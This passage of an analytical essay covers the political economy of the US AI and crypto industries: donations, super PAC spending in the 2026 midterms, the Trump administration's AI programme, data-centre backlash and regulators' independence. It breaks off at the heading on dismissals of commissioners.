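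Claypool classified 74 per cent of the money as Republican, but that figure depends on very few donors. Jeffrey and Janine Yass were the second-largest, giving $116 million. Jeffrey Yass made his fortune in financial trading and is on the list because he invested in ByteDance, which created TikTok. Without Musk and the Yasses, $297.5 million remains. About $101 million of that came from Republican-leaning donors, $103 million from Democratic-leaning ones, and $94 million from Horowitz and his wife and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose giving Claypool labelled bipartisan or tied to a single issue. On these figures, Musk moved to the right, while the rest of the industry's big donors were split.

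Musk fell out with Trump in June 2025 over a budget bill and talked about starting his own party. A coalition that gets nearly half its money from one person can lose that money quickly. The railroads and steelmakers that supported Republicans in the late nineteenth century were a much broader group.

Lobbying was less lopsided. Claypool found that technology companies spent $314 million on it in the first three quarters of 2025, second only to the drug industry's $341 million. The technology total includes companies such as eBay that have little at stake in AI policy. Technology companies and executives also gave $21.6 million to Trump's inauguration. Altman, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave $1 million; Claypool lists $50,000 from Anthropic. Google and Microsoft had given smaller amounts to Biden's inauguration in 2021, so such gifts reflect who won the election more than what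 the donors believed.

### How crypto won Democratic votes

The crypto industry is a good test of whether money can win over the party that loses an election. Its political prospects looked hopeless in November 2022, when FTX, one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy. Customers rushed to withdraw money from other crypto firms, and two major banks failed. Yet in July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law for stablecoins, digital tokens that a company promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it. On the same day, 78 Democrats voted for the Clarity Act, a broader bill on how to regulate crypto that had not passed the Senate by January 2026.

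In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain those votes. They first had to identify the crypto donors, since donors spell their names differently from one filing to the next and often call themselves retired. They traced everyone who had given to the industry's political committees, then searched the records for the names of crypto companies and billionaires. They used a program trained on more than 30,000 pairs of records to match entries from the same donor. They found $765 million in crypto money between 2021 and the summer of 2025, about two-thirds of it for Republicans.

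They then estimated the odds that each of the 212 voting House Democrats would support the bill. (A member with a 75 per cent chance of voting yes has odds of three to one.) Their equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁(Hispanic share) + β₂(high-income share) + β₃(ideology 1) + β₄(ideology 2) + β₅(crypto money),

where p is the probability of a yes vote. The first ideology score places members from left to right on the basis of their other votes, and scholars disagree about what the second one measures. Each β shows how much the logarithm of the odds changes when one factor rises by a unit and the others stay the same.

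| Increase in one factor | Change in odds of a yes on GENIUS | Change in odds of a yes on Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point more Hispanic residents in the district | +2.8% | +3.0% |
| One percentage point more households with incomes over $200,000 | +6.6% | +7.4% |
| One-hundredth of a point to the right on the main ideology score | +10.5% | +10.3% |
| $1,000 more in crypto money | +0.2% | +0.1% |

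Given one Democrat who voted for the GENIUS Act and one who voted against it, the model gives the supporter the higher probability of voting for it about 90 per cent of the time. The member's age, the margin of victory and the district's presidential vote made no difference. Ferguson and colleagues did not expect the result for Hispanic districts, which they suspect reflects the industry's promise of cheaper ways to send money to relatives abroad.

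By the table's figures, $100,000 from crypto donors would raise the odds of a yes on GENIUS by about 22 per cent, taking a member from a 50 per cent chance to 55 per cent. About $500,000 would have the same effect as a move of a tenth of a point to the right on the ideology score. But more than half the Democrats received less than $10,000 from these donors, and a fifth received nothing. Direct contributions and advertising on their behalf can't explain why many of these members voted yes. For the Clarity Act, the effect of money also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

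Another problem is that donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. In an earlier study, Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen partly avoided this by tracking whether Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 later voted to weaken them. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry raised the odds of such a switch by 13.9 per cent. The crypto paper has no comparable before-and-after test, and it acknowledges that other factors may have played a role.

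The change among Democrats was also smaller than it appears. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for an earlier crypto bill similar to the Clarity Act, only seven fewer than later voted for Clarity itself. Most of the party followed President Biden in opposing the earlier bill, but the industry had won over about a third of House Democrats before it won over the White House.

Fear of the crypto industry's spending may explain some of what direct contributions do not. The industry's main political group, Fairshake, is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Democratic primary for the Senate and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and both lost. Democrats who had received nothing from crypto could still have feared similar spending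 against them. The model would not capture this effect because it counts only money spent on members who were in the House in 2025. AI companies and investors copied Fairshake's approach for the 2026 elections.

The law gave crypto companies federal rules and some respectability. It requires stablecoin issuers to hold safe assets that they can sell quickly, and it appears to forbid them to pay interest. But one large issuer was soon advertising returns of 10 per cent on coins that customers lent out through affiliated companies. An industry can readily accept a new regulatory law if it expects weak enforcement, and the government also closed the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team, while the Securities and Exchange Commission took a hands-off approach.

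AI companies may find this harder to repeat. Few voters cared about stablecoins, so a Democrat could support the bill at little risk, but AI affects jobs, schools and electricity bills. In 2024, Ferguson doubted that crypto was the biggest source of political money, since oil, finance and the rest of the technology industry gave more. In *Tech Capital Is Dominating American Politics* (2025), Ferguson argues that the Democratic Party is already deeply divided between the interests of working people and those of capital, especially investors in AI and crypto.

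### The AI programme in government

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The next day he stood beside Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on American data centres over four years. Musk, then working in the White House, wrote that the partners did not have the money, and Altman said Musk was wrong.

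In July 2025 the government published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Agencies were to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, offer federal land for both, and help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to allies. The Federal Trade Commission was to review investigations begun under Biden that might burden AI development. On safety, the plan called for government testing of powerful models for national security risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and for research on how the models work.

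The government also bought stakes in companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants already awarded to Intel under a law Biden signed in 2022. A month earlier, the Defense Department had agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths for magnets. Reagan's Republicans would have called such purchases socialism, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist, supported the Intel deal.

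Competition with China was the main justification for all of this. Walter Russell Mead writes that the technology leaders around Trump expect the Chinese Communist Party's control of money and people to give it an advantage that the United States will struggle to overcome. They also see Europe as a warning about regulation. Mead shares much of that concern and notes that only four of the fifty most valuable technology companies in January 2026 were European. That count doesn't show that regulation caused Europe's weakness in technology, which predates its AI law by decades.

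The Trump administration's chip policy was hard to reconcile with the idea that winning the AI race with China was its overriding aim, because it let China buy America's main advantage in return for a share of the revenue. Biden barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Trump tightened the rules in April 2025, then let Nvidia resume sales of a less powerful chip, the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 per cent. Nvidia argued that Chinese developers who could not buy its chips would build their own industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and buys chips rather than selling them, wanted the restrictions kept tight.

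Parts of the programme had support from both parties before Trump returned. Biden began the export controls and the chip subsidies, and in his last week he ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres. This shared support makes the programme more likely to survive a change of government. It also makes those parts harder to credit to the AI coalition, because Democrats had adopted them before much of the industry turned to Trump.

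### Where AI firms fall on Ferguson's axes

Ferguson sorted the companies of the 1930s by how much they had to fear from unions and how much they depended on foreign markets. Anthropic's filings for a share sale in late 2026 make it possible to try the same exercise with an AI developer. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and $3.2 billion on staff.

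Staff therefore cost about 19 per cent of revenue. But Ferguson compared wages with value added, or output minus bought-in materials. If rented computing counts as a material, Anthropic's value added was about $7.3 billion and its staff cost 43 per cent of that, which is not low. The calculation is rough, and much of the pay was in shares. Still, Anthropic does not look like Standard Oil on this measure. It can accept unions for a different reason: its own well-paid engineers have shown little interest in joining one.

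The same calculation of value added doesn't work for OpenAI, because the result is negative. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked figures showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid this one supplier more than it earned in revenue.

Ferguson's wage axis also leaves out that AI companies can benefit when wages rise elsewhere, because other employers then have more reason to buy software that replaces workers. Mead thinks this helps explain why technology leaders can live with stronger unions and limits on immigration, which retailers and builders would fight. But although AI companies have less to fear from strikes than General Motors did, they perhaps have more to fear from legislation. A union that can't raise Anthropic's wage bill much could still campaign for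 laws on where employers may use AI.

Technology companies look internationalist on trade in some ways and nationalist in others. Their customers are worldwide, and their best chips come from Taiwan. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers and many chips from his new tariffs, which suited them. But Mead points out that tariffs on most goods matter much less to Meta than to Walmart, so the industry could accept the tariffs Trump's voters wanted. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, is more internationalist than Anthropic, which would rather limit China's access to chips. The companies in Ferguson's account also differed over foreign rivals, though he would have put Nvidia and Anthropic in the same industry.

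Computing costs may now matter more to the companies' politics than wages or tariffs. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that it still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of extra computing at short notice and recorded a $2 billion charge for matching donations. It had also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, a sum equal to about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven of these spending contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of them by value.

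These contracts tie Anthropic to suppliers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Musk's SpaceX. If a new government slowed the growth of AI, Anthropic would still owe the money, and the suppliers would risk not being paid. Companies that disagree about safety rules therefore share an interest in fast permits, cheap power and rising demand. Anthropic is a poor example of Trump's business support, because it gave him little and has asked for more regulation than its rivals, but it will need much the same things from any president.

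### What the programme offers voters

The Action Plan has a clear economic idea, which is that the government should remove obstacles so that the United States can build AI faster than China. It also promises that AI will complement American workers instead of replacing them, and that it will bring new medicines and better-paid jobs. These promises are closer to a forecast than to the moral vision that Gary Gerstle finds in successful political orders. The plan offers most families no specific benefit comparable to the pensions or union contracts that New Dealers could point to.

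Mead also thinks the technology leaders have yet to find their equivalent of the homestead. In the 1860s Republicans gave public land to railroads, but they also gave it to settlers under the Homestead Act. In the twentieth century cheap mortgages and new highways tied middle-class families to the businesses that built the suburbs. Mead calls the technology leaders "Tech Hamiltonians", after Alexander Hamilton, who wanted government and business to build national power together. The nearest thing to a homestead he describes is an alliance against expensive professionals. AI could make lawyers, doctors and universities cheaper, and Trump's voters resent the people who work in those professions. But Mead expects AI to put millions of working-class people out of work as well, and many of Trump's supporters were horrified when he ordered officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

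In *Palantir and the New Order*, Varoufakis (2026) believes the industry already has its ideology, "techlordism". In his view, it justifies replacing people with algorithms, handing public data and government systems to private companies, and taking over finance, much as neoliberalism served bankers. Much of his essay is a satirical paraphrase of a Palantir post, so it is better evidence of what the company's enemies fear than of what its executives believe. Neoliberalism also had the support of small-business owners and religious families, and Varoufakis doesn't identify comparable supporters of techlordism.

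The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pays more attention to public money. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that companies first used the race with China to fend off regulation and now use it to win government support. The government's stake in Intel and its offer of federal land fit this argument. The argument also suggests that the programme could last without inspiring anyone, if enough companies and agencies came to depend on it.

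Others think the alliance is a temporary bargain. A guest on WNYC Studios' *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America* called the technology leaders' politics "craven and cynical and opportunistic" and expected them to follow their interests. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, warned Krugman in *Talking With Ro Khanna* against treating it all as transactional. He described an influential group in the industry who see themselves as builders, like the heroes of Ayn Rand's novels, and their critics as paper-pushers. Some of Trump's team have changed parties before and may do so again. In the Hoover Institution's *It's Morning Again in America*, Andreessen noted that the team contains many former Democrats, beginning with Trump himself.

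For the large companies, the bargain explanation fits best. They gave to both presidents' inaugurations and had lawsuits or contracts at stake. Google paid $22 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube. It was the biggest company payment on Claypool's list. Thiel's support is older and does not seem to depend on such favours. Vance once worked for Thiel's investment firm, won his Senate seat in 2022 with $15 million of Thiel's money, and became vice president in 2025. In March 2025 he told an audience of investors and founders that he was "a proud member" of both the technology and the populist wings of Trump's coalition.

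## 2026: AI industry money, data centres and the midterm elections

By November 2025, the technology and populist wings of Trump's coalition were openly at odds over AI. The White House wanted to stop states from regulating the industry, but Marjorie Taylor Greene, one of the best-known populists in Congress, wrote that states must keep the right to do so. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, also noted that Democrats had just won off-year elections wherever they had campaigned for limits on AI. A year later, Democrats won both houses of Congress in the first national campaign in which AI companies and their investors ran their own super PACs.

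### Two networks with opposite aims

The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and copied the methods of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* puts the network's receipts at $75.1 million by the end of March 2026. Nearly all of that came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump.

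Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for policy work can spend more of its other money on campaigns. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists another $30 million that the nonprofit received from undisclosed donors.

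Both networks have a Democratic arm and a Republican arm. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas the network promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". In Schlozman's terms, the network is behaving like a pressure group, since a group that anchored either party could not easily run both advertisements.

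### How much the industry spent

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from under $30 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up what AI companies and their leading figures gave to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports what Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised. Much of the money a group raises goes to staff or general advertising, or stays in the bank. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counts only spending for or against candidates for Congress. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) also counts only this spending, but separates the industry's supporters from its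 sceptics.

| Amount | What it counts | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| $75.1 million | Money received by Leading the Future (Public Citizen) | End of March |
| Over $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised (Axios) | Mid-April |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and their leading figures to super PACs and nonprofits (Campaign Legal Center) | Late September |
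| Over $29 million | Spending on candidates by pro-industry groups alone (Rouhandeh) | Late October |
| $79 million | Spending on candidates for Congress by AI super PACs on both sides (White) | 3 November |

White's figure of $79 million across 68 races is the best measure of what the AI groups spent on congressional elections. It leaves out state elections, for which Meta alone set aside $65 million, and Elon Musk's spending. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Musk spent $446 million on the midterms, more than five times as much as all the AI super PACs together. Musk owns an AI business, but his political interests go well beyond it, so treating all of this as AI money would be misleading.

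White counts $50.2 million of the AI groups' spending as benefiting Democrats and $28.8 million as benefiting Republicans. About $27 million of the Democratic total went into a single Democratic primary in Manhattan, where White apparently counts an attack on one Democrat as help for the others. Outside that race, the groups spent somewhat more to benefit Republicans.

### The Manhattan primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running for Congress in the state's 12th District and was then far from the front of a crowded field. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI models. The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, portrayed him as a tool of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about an AI catastrophe.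 Bores replied that the industry was terrified he would stand up to it on behalf of workers and children. He gained support after the attacks began, and Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that the crypto industry's methods did not work for AI.

Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for Bores because it includes other groups that favour safety rules. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million into supporting him. The result therefore doesn't show that the attacks beat Bores, or that his supporters wasted their money, since he might have done worse without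 it.

Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the nomination went to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to know that anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry would become a target. Public First wanted them to know that they would have support. If the threat worked, it led legislators not to write certain bills, which election results can't show. Some evidence suggests it did not work very well. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts,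 says lawmakers there and elsewhere are asking how far they can go in regulating AI, not whether to regulate it. She has an AI bill of her own, so she has an interest in saying so.

### South Carolina and the contested seats

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge found that contested general-election races had received just 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending. White reports that 72 per cent of the money she tracked went to competitive races, but this is compatible with Sledge's finding because White's figure includes crypto money and primaries.

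The network spent heavily on only one contested seat, in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. A group that supports Democratic Senate candidates ran an ad claiming that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign".

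White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI industry's support for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, Rouhandeh at $4.5 million and Stan at $4.8 million. Rouhandeh's figure was more than three times what pro-industry groups had spent supporting any other candidate. The money paid for advertising but also gave Andrews her best evidence that Graham would favour the industry. Andrews won, after a New York Times/Siena poll in late October had shown them tied at 48 per cent.

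A Democratic victory in South Carolina is remarkable, but Andrews had also promised to lower costs, end the war and fix health care. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas too, their first there since 1932, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 on that race. Democrats could evidently win in very Republican states even when their opponent did not have millions from the AI industry.

Public First also had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than their position on AI.

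### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Put together, these figures give

(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) = 84 / 92 ≈ 91%.

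If Fairshake had also given small sums to another hundred candidates who were certain to win, its win rate would have risen to 184 out of 192, or 96 per cent, without changing the result of any race. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

Even the record in competitive races doesn't measure Fairshake's influence, because the candidates it helped might have won anyway, or lost by more, without its money. To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare similar races with and without the money, which is difficult because super PACs don't choose their races at random. In Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. He won, in a year when Democrats were winning in places they had not won for decades, but the spending may still have reduced his vote.

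Brown's victory matters mainly for how other politicians interpret it. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake than they did after Brown lost in 2024. AI groups had hoped to inspire the same fear.

### The data centre votes

On the same day as the congressional elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40. These votes are clearer evidence than the congressional races because each measure dealt with a single subject, and people could vote for restrictions whichever party they preferred. They don't measure national opinion, though, and communities already angry about a project were probably the most likely to hold a vote.

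Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of data centres in their own area. The question was about living near one, so someone who uses a chatbot every day could still object because of noise or electricity prices. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats data centres as a proxy for fears about jobs and the power of a few companies. Both motives are probably present, and the result of a ballot measure can't separate them.

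Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Analysts cited in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) still expected investment in AI to stay strong in 2027.

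Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about safety rules, the issue the two super PAC networks were fighting over, but both companies need enormous amounts of computing power. Local voters who oppose data centres are therefore against something the whole AI coalition wants.

### Why did Republicans lose?

Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, who thinks voters punished Republicans for high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. He also considers anger at the government's support for the technology industry a powerful cause. Trahan gives AI more weight, saying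 it is obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won. She cites exit polls in which voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice for Congress.

Many people worry about AI when asked about it, but it ranks low when compared with other issues. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In a CNN poll in September, more than 75 per cent had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Both polls measured what people think of AI once a pollster has raised it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, compared the importance of 39 issues among more than 6,000 people. AI had risen more than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th. Rogelberg reported that result in June, so AI may have moved higher by November.

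Poll results also depend on the name a pollster uses. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, cites a November 2025 poll by David Shor of Blue Rose on net favourability, the share of people with a good opinion minus the share with a bad one. The seven largest technology companies averaged +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. A candidate can therefore do well by attacking Big Tech among people who like most of its companies. Similarly, a question about "data centres" may draw more negative answers than one about the services that run on them.

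*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) gives the most convincing account. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Democrats gained in too many places for one industry's unpopularity to explain it. But data centres could still have moved enough votes to matter in a close contest like South Carolina. In Ohio, Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". The idea that voters rejected the AI programme as a whole has the least support, since few of them voted mainly on that basis.

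Researchers could learn more by comparing Democratic gains in counties with a disputed data centre to those in similar counties without one. Democrats also ran a small test themselves, buying $4 million of advertising about AI in four competitive House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). Victories there would not be enough to show that the advertisements worked, because Democrats were also gaining in districts without them.

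### Quiet and noisy issues

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has the most influence on issues that voters ignore. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians relied on companies for expertise and settled much of the policy in private. Once voters care about an issue, a politician can gain by opposing business, and a company's expertise and access help it less. Executives had more trouble defending their pay, for example, because newspapers covered it and ordinary people had opinions about it.

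Crypto fits this theory well. Only a small minority of Americans own any, and the industry won over many Democrats on bills that few voters had heard of. Leading the Future tried to repeat this with AI, which most people had begun to worry about. Its advertisements in Utah and Texas were about who was for or against Trump. Those advertisements and its retreat from contested races look like attempts to keep voters from focusing on AI. But its attack on Bores had the opposite effect. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

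The theory doesn't explain the industry's biggest defeat in Washington as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Few voters were following AI policy closely then, but child-safety groups and state officials from both parties were. An industry can lose on a quiet issue if other organised groups know the subject and want something different.

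AI policy also covers many issues, and some get much more public attention than others. Anyone can have an opinion on a data centre at the edge of town, but very few people will follow an argument over which companies a federal safety law covers, what outside testers may see, or which state laws it overrides. If Culpepper is right, AI companies will keep losing local fights over construction and do considerably better when federal law is drafted. The new Congress will be the first chance to test this prediction.

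### Have Democrats accepted the AI programme?

Gerstle looks at whether an opposing party keeps an order's core policies when it has the power to drop them. Democrats do not have that power yet. They take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. For now, their campaigns and proposals are the only evidence of what they would do.

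Some Democrats want the party to have better relations with the industry. In *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, a report published by the Chamber of Progress, former Biden official Dave Vorland argues that Biden's hostility to technology companies cost the party support among working-class voters and young men. Saunders, a political scientist, thinks few Democratic policymakers share this view, and warns that technology companies help fund the Chamber of Progress. He counts Bores, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Congressman Ritchie Torres of New York among the pro-AI Democrats. If he is right about Bores, Leading the Future spent over $8 million against a Democrat who was broadly friendly to AI but wanted to regulate it.

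Other Democrats campaign against the industry. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Brown's victory speech: "I do not work for data centers." According to Newsroom America, Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Even these Democrats disagree about how far to go. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year pause on data centres, the first by any state. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had wanted three years and is trying to extend the pause.

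Trahan's position is between these two. She and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a federal safety bill in the summer of 2026, and she now wants to strengthen it to let the government order a developer to pause a dangerous model. But she also argues that good rules would help America keep its lead in AI. Hashim expects Congress to pass a tougher bill than theirs in early 2027, with narrower language on overriding state laws. Such a bill would still give the industry part of the national rulebook it wants.

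Most Democrats seem to accept that the United States should lead in AI, as they did under Biden, but they do not accept light regulation, and many oppose rapid construction of data centres. Eisenhower kept Social Security partly because he feared voters would punish him for ending it, but few Democrats in 2026 had reason to expect punishment for regulating AI. On this evidence, the programme does not pass the acquiescence test, although a Democratic president who needed AI investment for growth might behave differently from a Democratic Senate candidate.

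### Republicans against their own president's policy

Republicans in Congress are, on average, friendlier to the industry than Democrats. Newsweek scored members from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Trump has defended data centres, saying that communities that reject them will end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*.

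Some of Trump's supporters are among the AI industry's harshest critics. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri warns that a handful of companies are gathering unprecedented political power. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) treats Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Sanders, a socialist senator, as unlikely allies in the backlash against the industry. Humans First, a group led by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, has organised protests against data centres and says it speaks for Trump's base. People close to the administration told Axios that the group has no influence in the White House, and some conservatives accuse it of being a front for the left.

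Republicans facing election have also begun to adjust their positions on data centres. Husted welcomed data centres to Ohio as lieutenant governor. By 2026 he was sponsoring a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but he still lost the election.

These critics may find it easier to block the AI programme together than to replace it. Saunders points out that Hawley and Lina Khan, Biden's head of the Federal Trade Commission, sound alike on corporate power. But Khan mostly challenged mergers, while Hawley wants to change the law that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts. Casar hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, where they have agreed before, but they would be much less likely to agree on a new federal agency for AI.

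The industry has started to adapt as well. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation, partly because they are preparing for a possible Democratic president in 2029. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

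## 2025–2026: what has happened to the independence of regulators

The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 can try to pass tougher rules for AI, but the agencies that would enforce them now answer to President Trump much more directly than two years ago. He has dismissed commissioners whom earlier presidents would have had to keep, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could. Conservative lawyers had wanted that ruling since the 1980s, long before AI was an important industry, but it affects most of the federal agencies that make decisions about AI.

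### What protected a regulator

The Federal Trade Commission has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. Until 2026, the law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which did not cover policy disagreements. Separate civil service laws protect most of the staff.

Funding also affects a regulator's independence. Congress does not control the budget of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Federal Trade Commission has to ask Congress for money every year, and the White House budget office can influence how the agency spends it.

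Courts protect regulators' independence indirectly. Because a company can ask a judge to overturn a rule or a penalty, an agency has a reason to follow the law and the evidence whoever is president. But judges rarely order an agency to pursue a case it has decided to drop, so court review protects companies from too much enforcement better than it protects the public from too little.

Even with these protections, presidents had plenty of influence. They chose the chairman, and outgoing chairmen usually resigned, so a new president could expect a friendly majority fairly soon. The protections slowed him down and kept members of the other party on the commissions, where they could read the files, vote no and publish their reasons.

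### The February 2025 order

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), that brought the independent agencies under White House supervision. They had to submit important rules for White House review before publishing them, as ordinary departments had done since the 1980s. The budget office would check whether their spending matched the president's priorities and could block spending on particular projects, as far as the law allowed. Each agency also had to appoint a liaison to the White House.

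One section of the order makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on every employee of the executive branch, including in new rules and in court. For example, if the Federal Trade Commission's lawyers believe that an old consumer law covers a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice, but the attorney general disagrees, the lawyers need permission to argue their view in court. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks.

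### The dismissals

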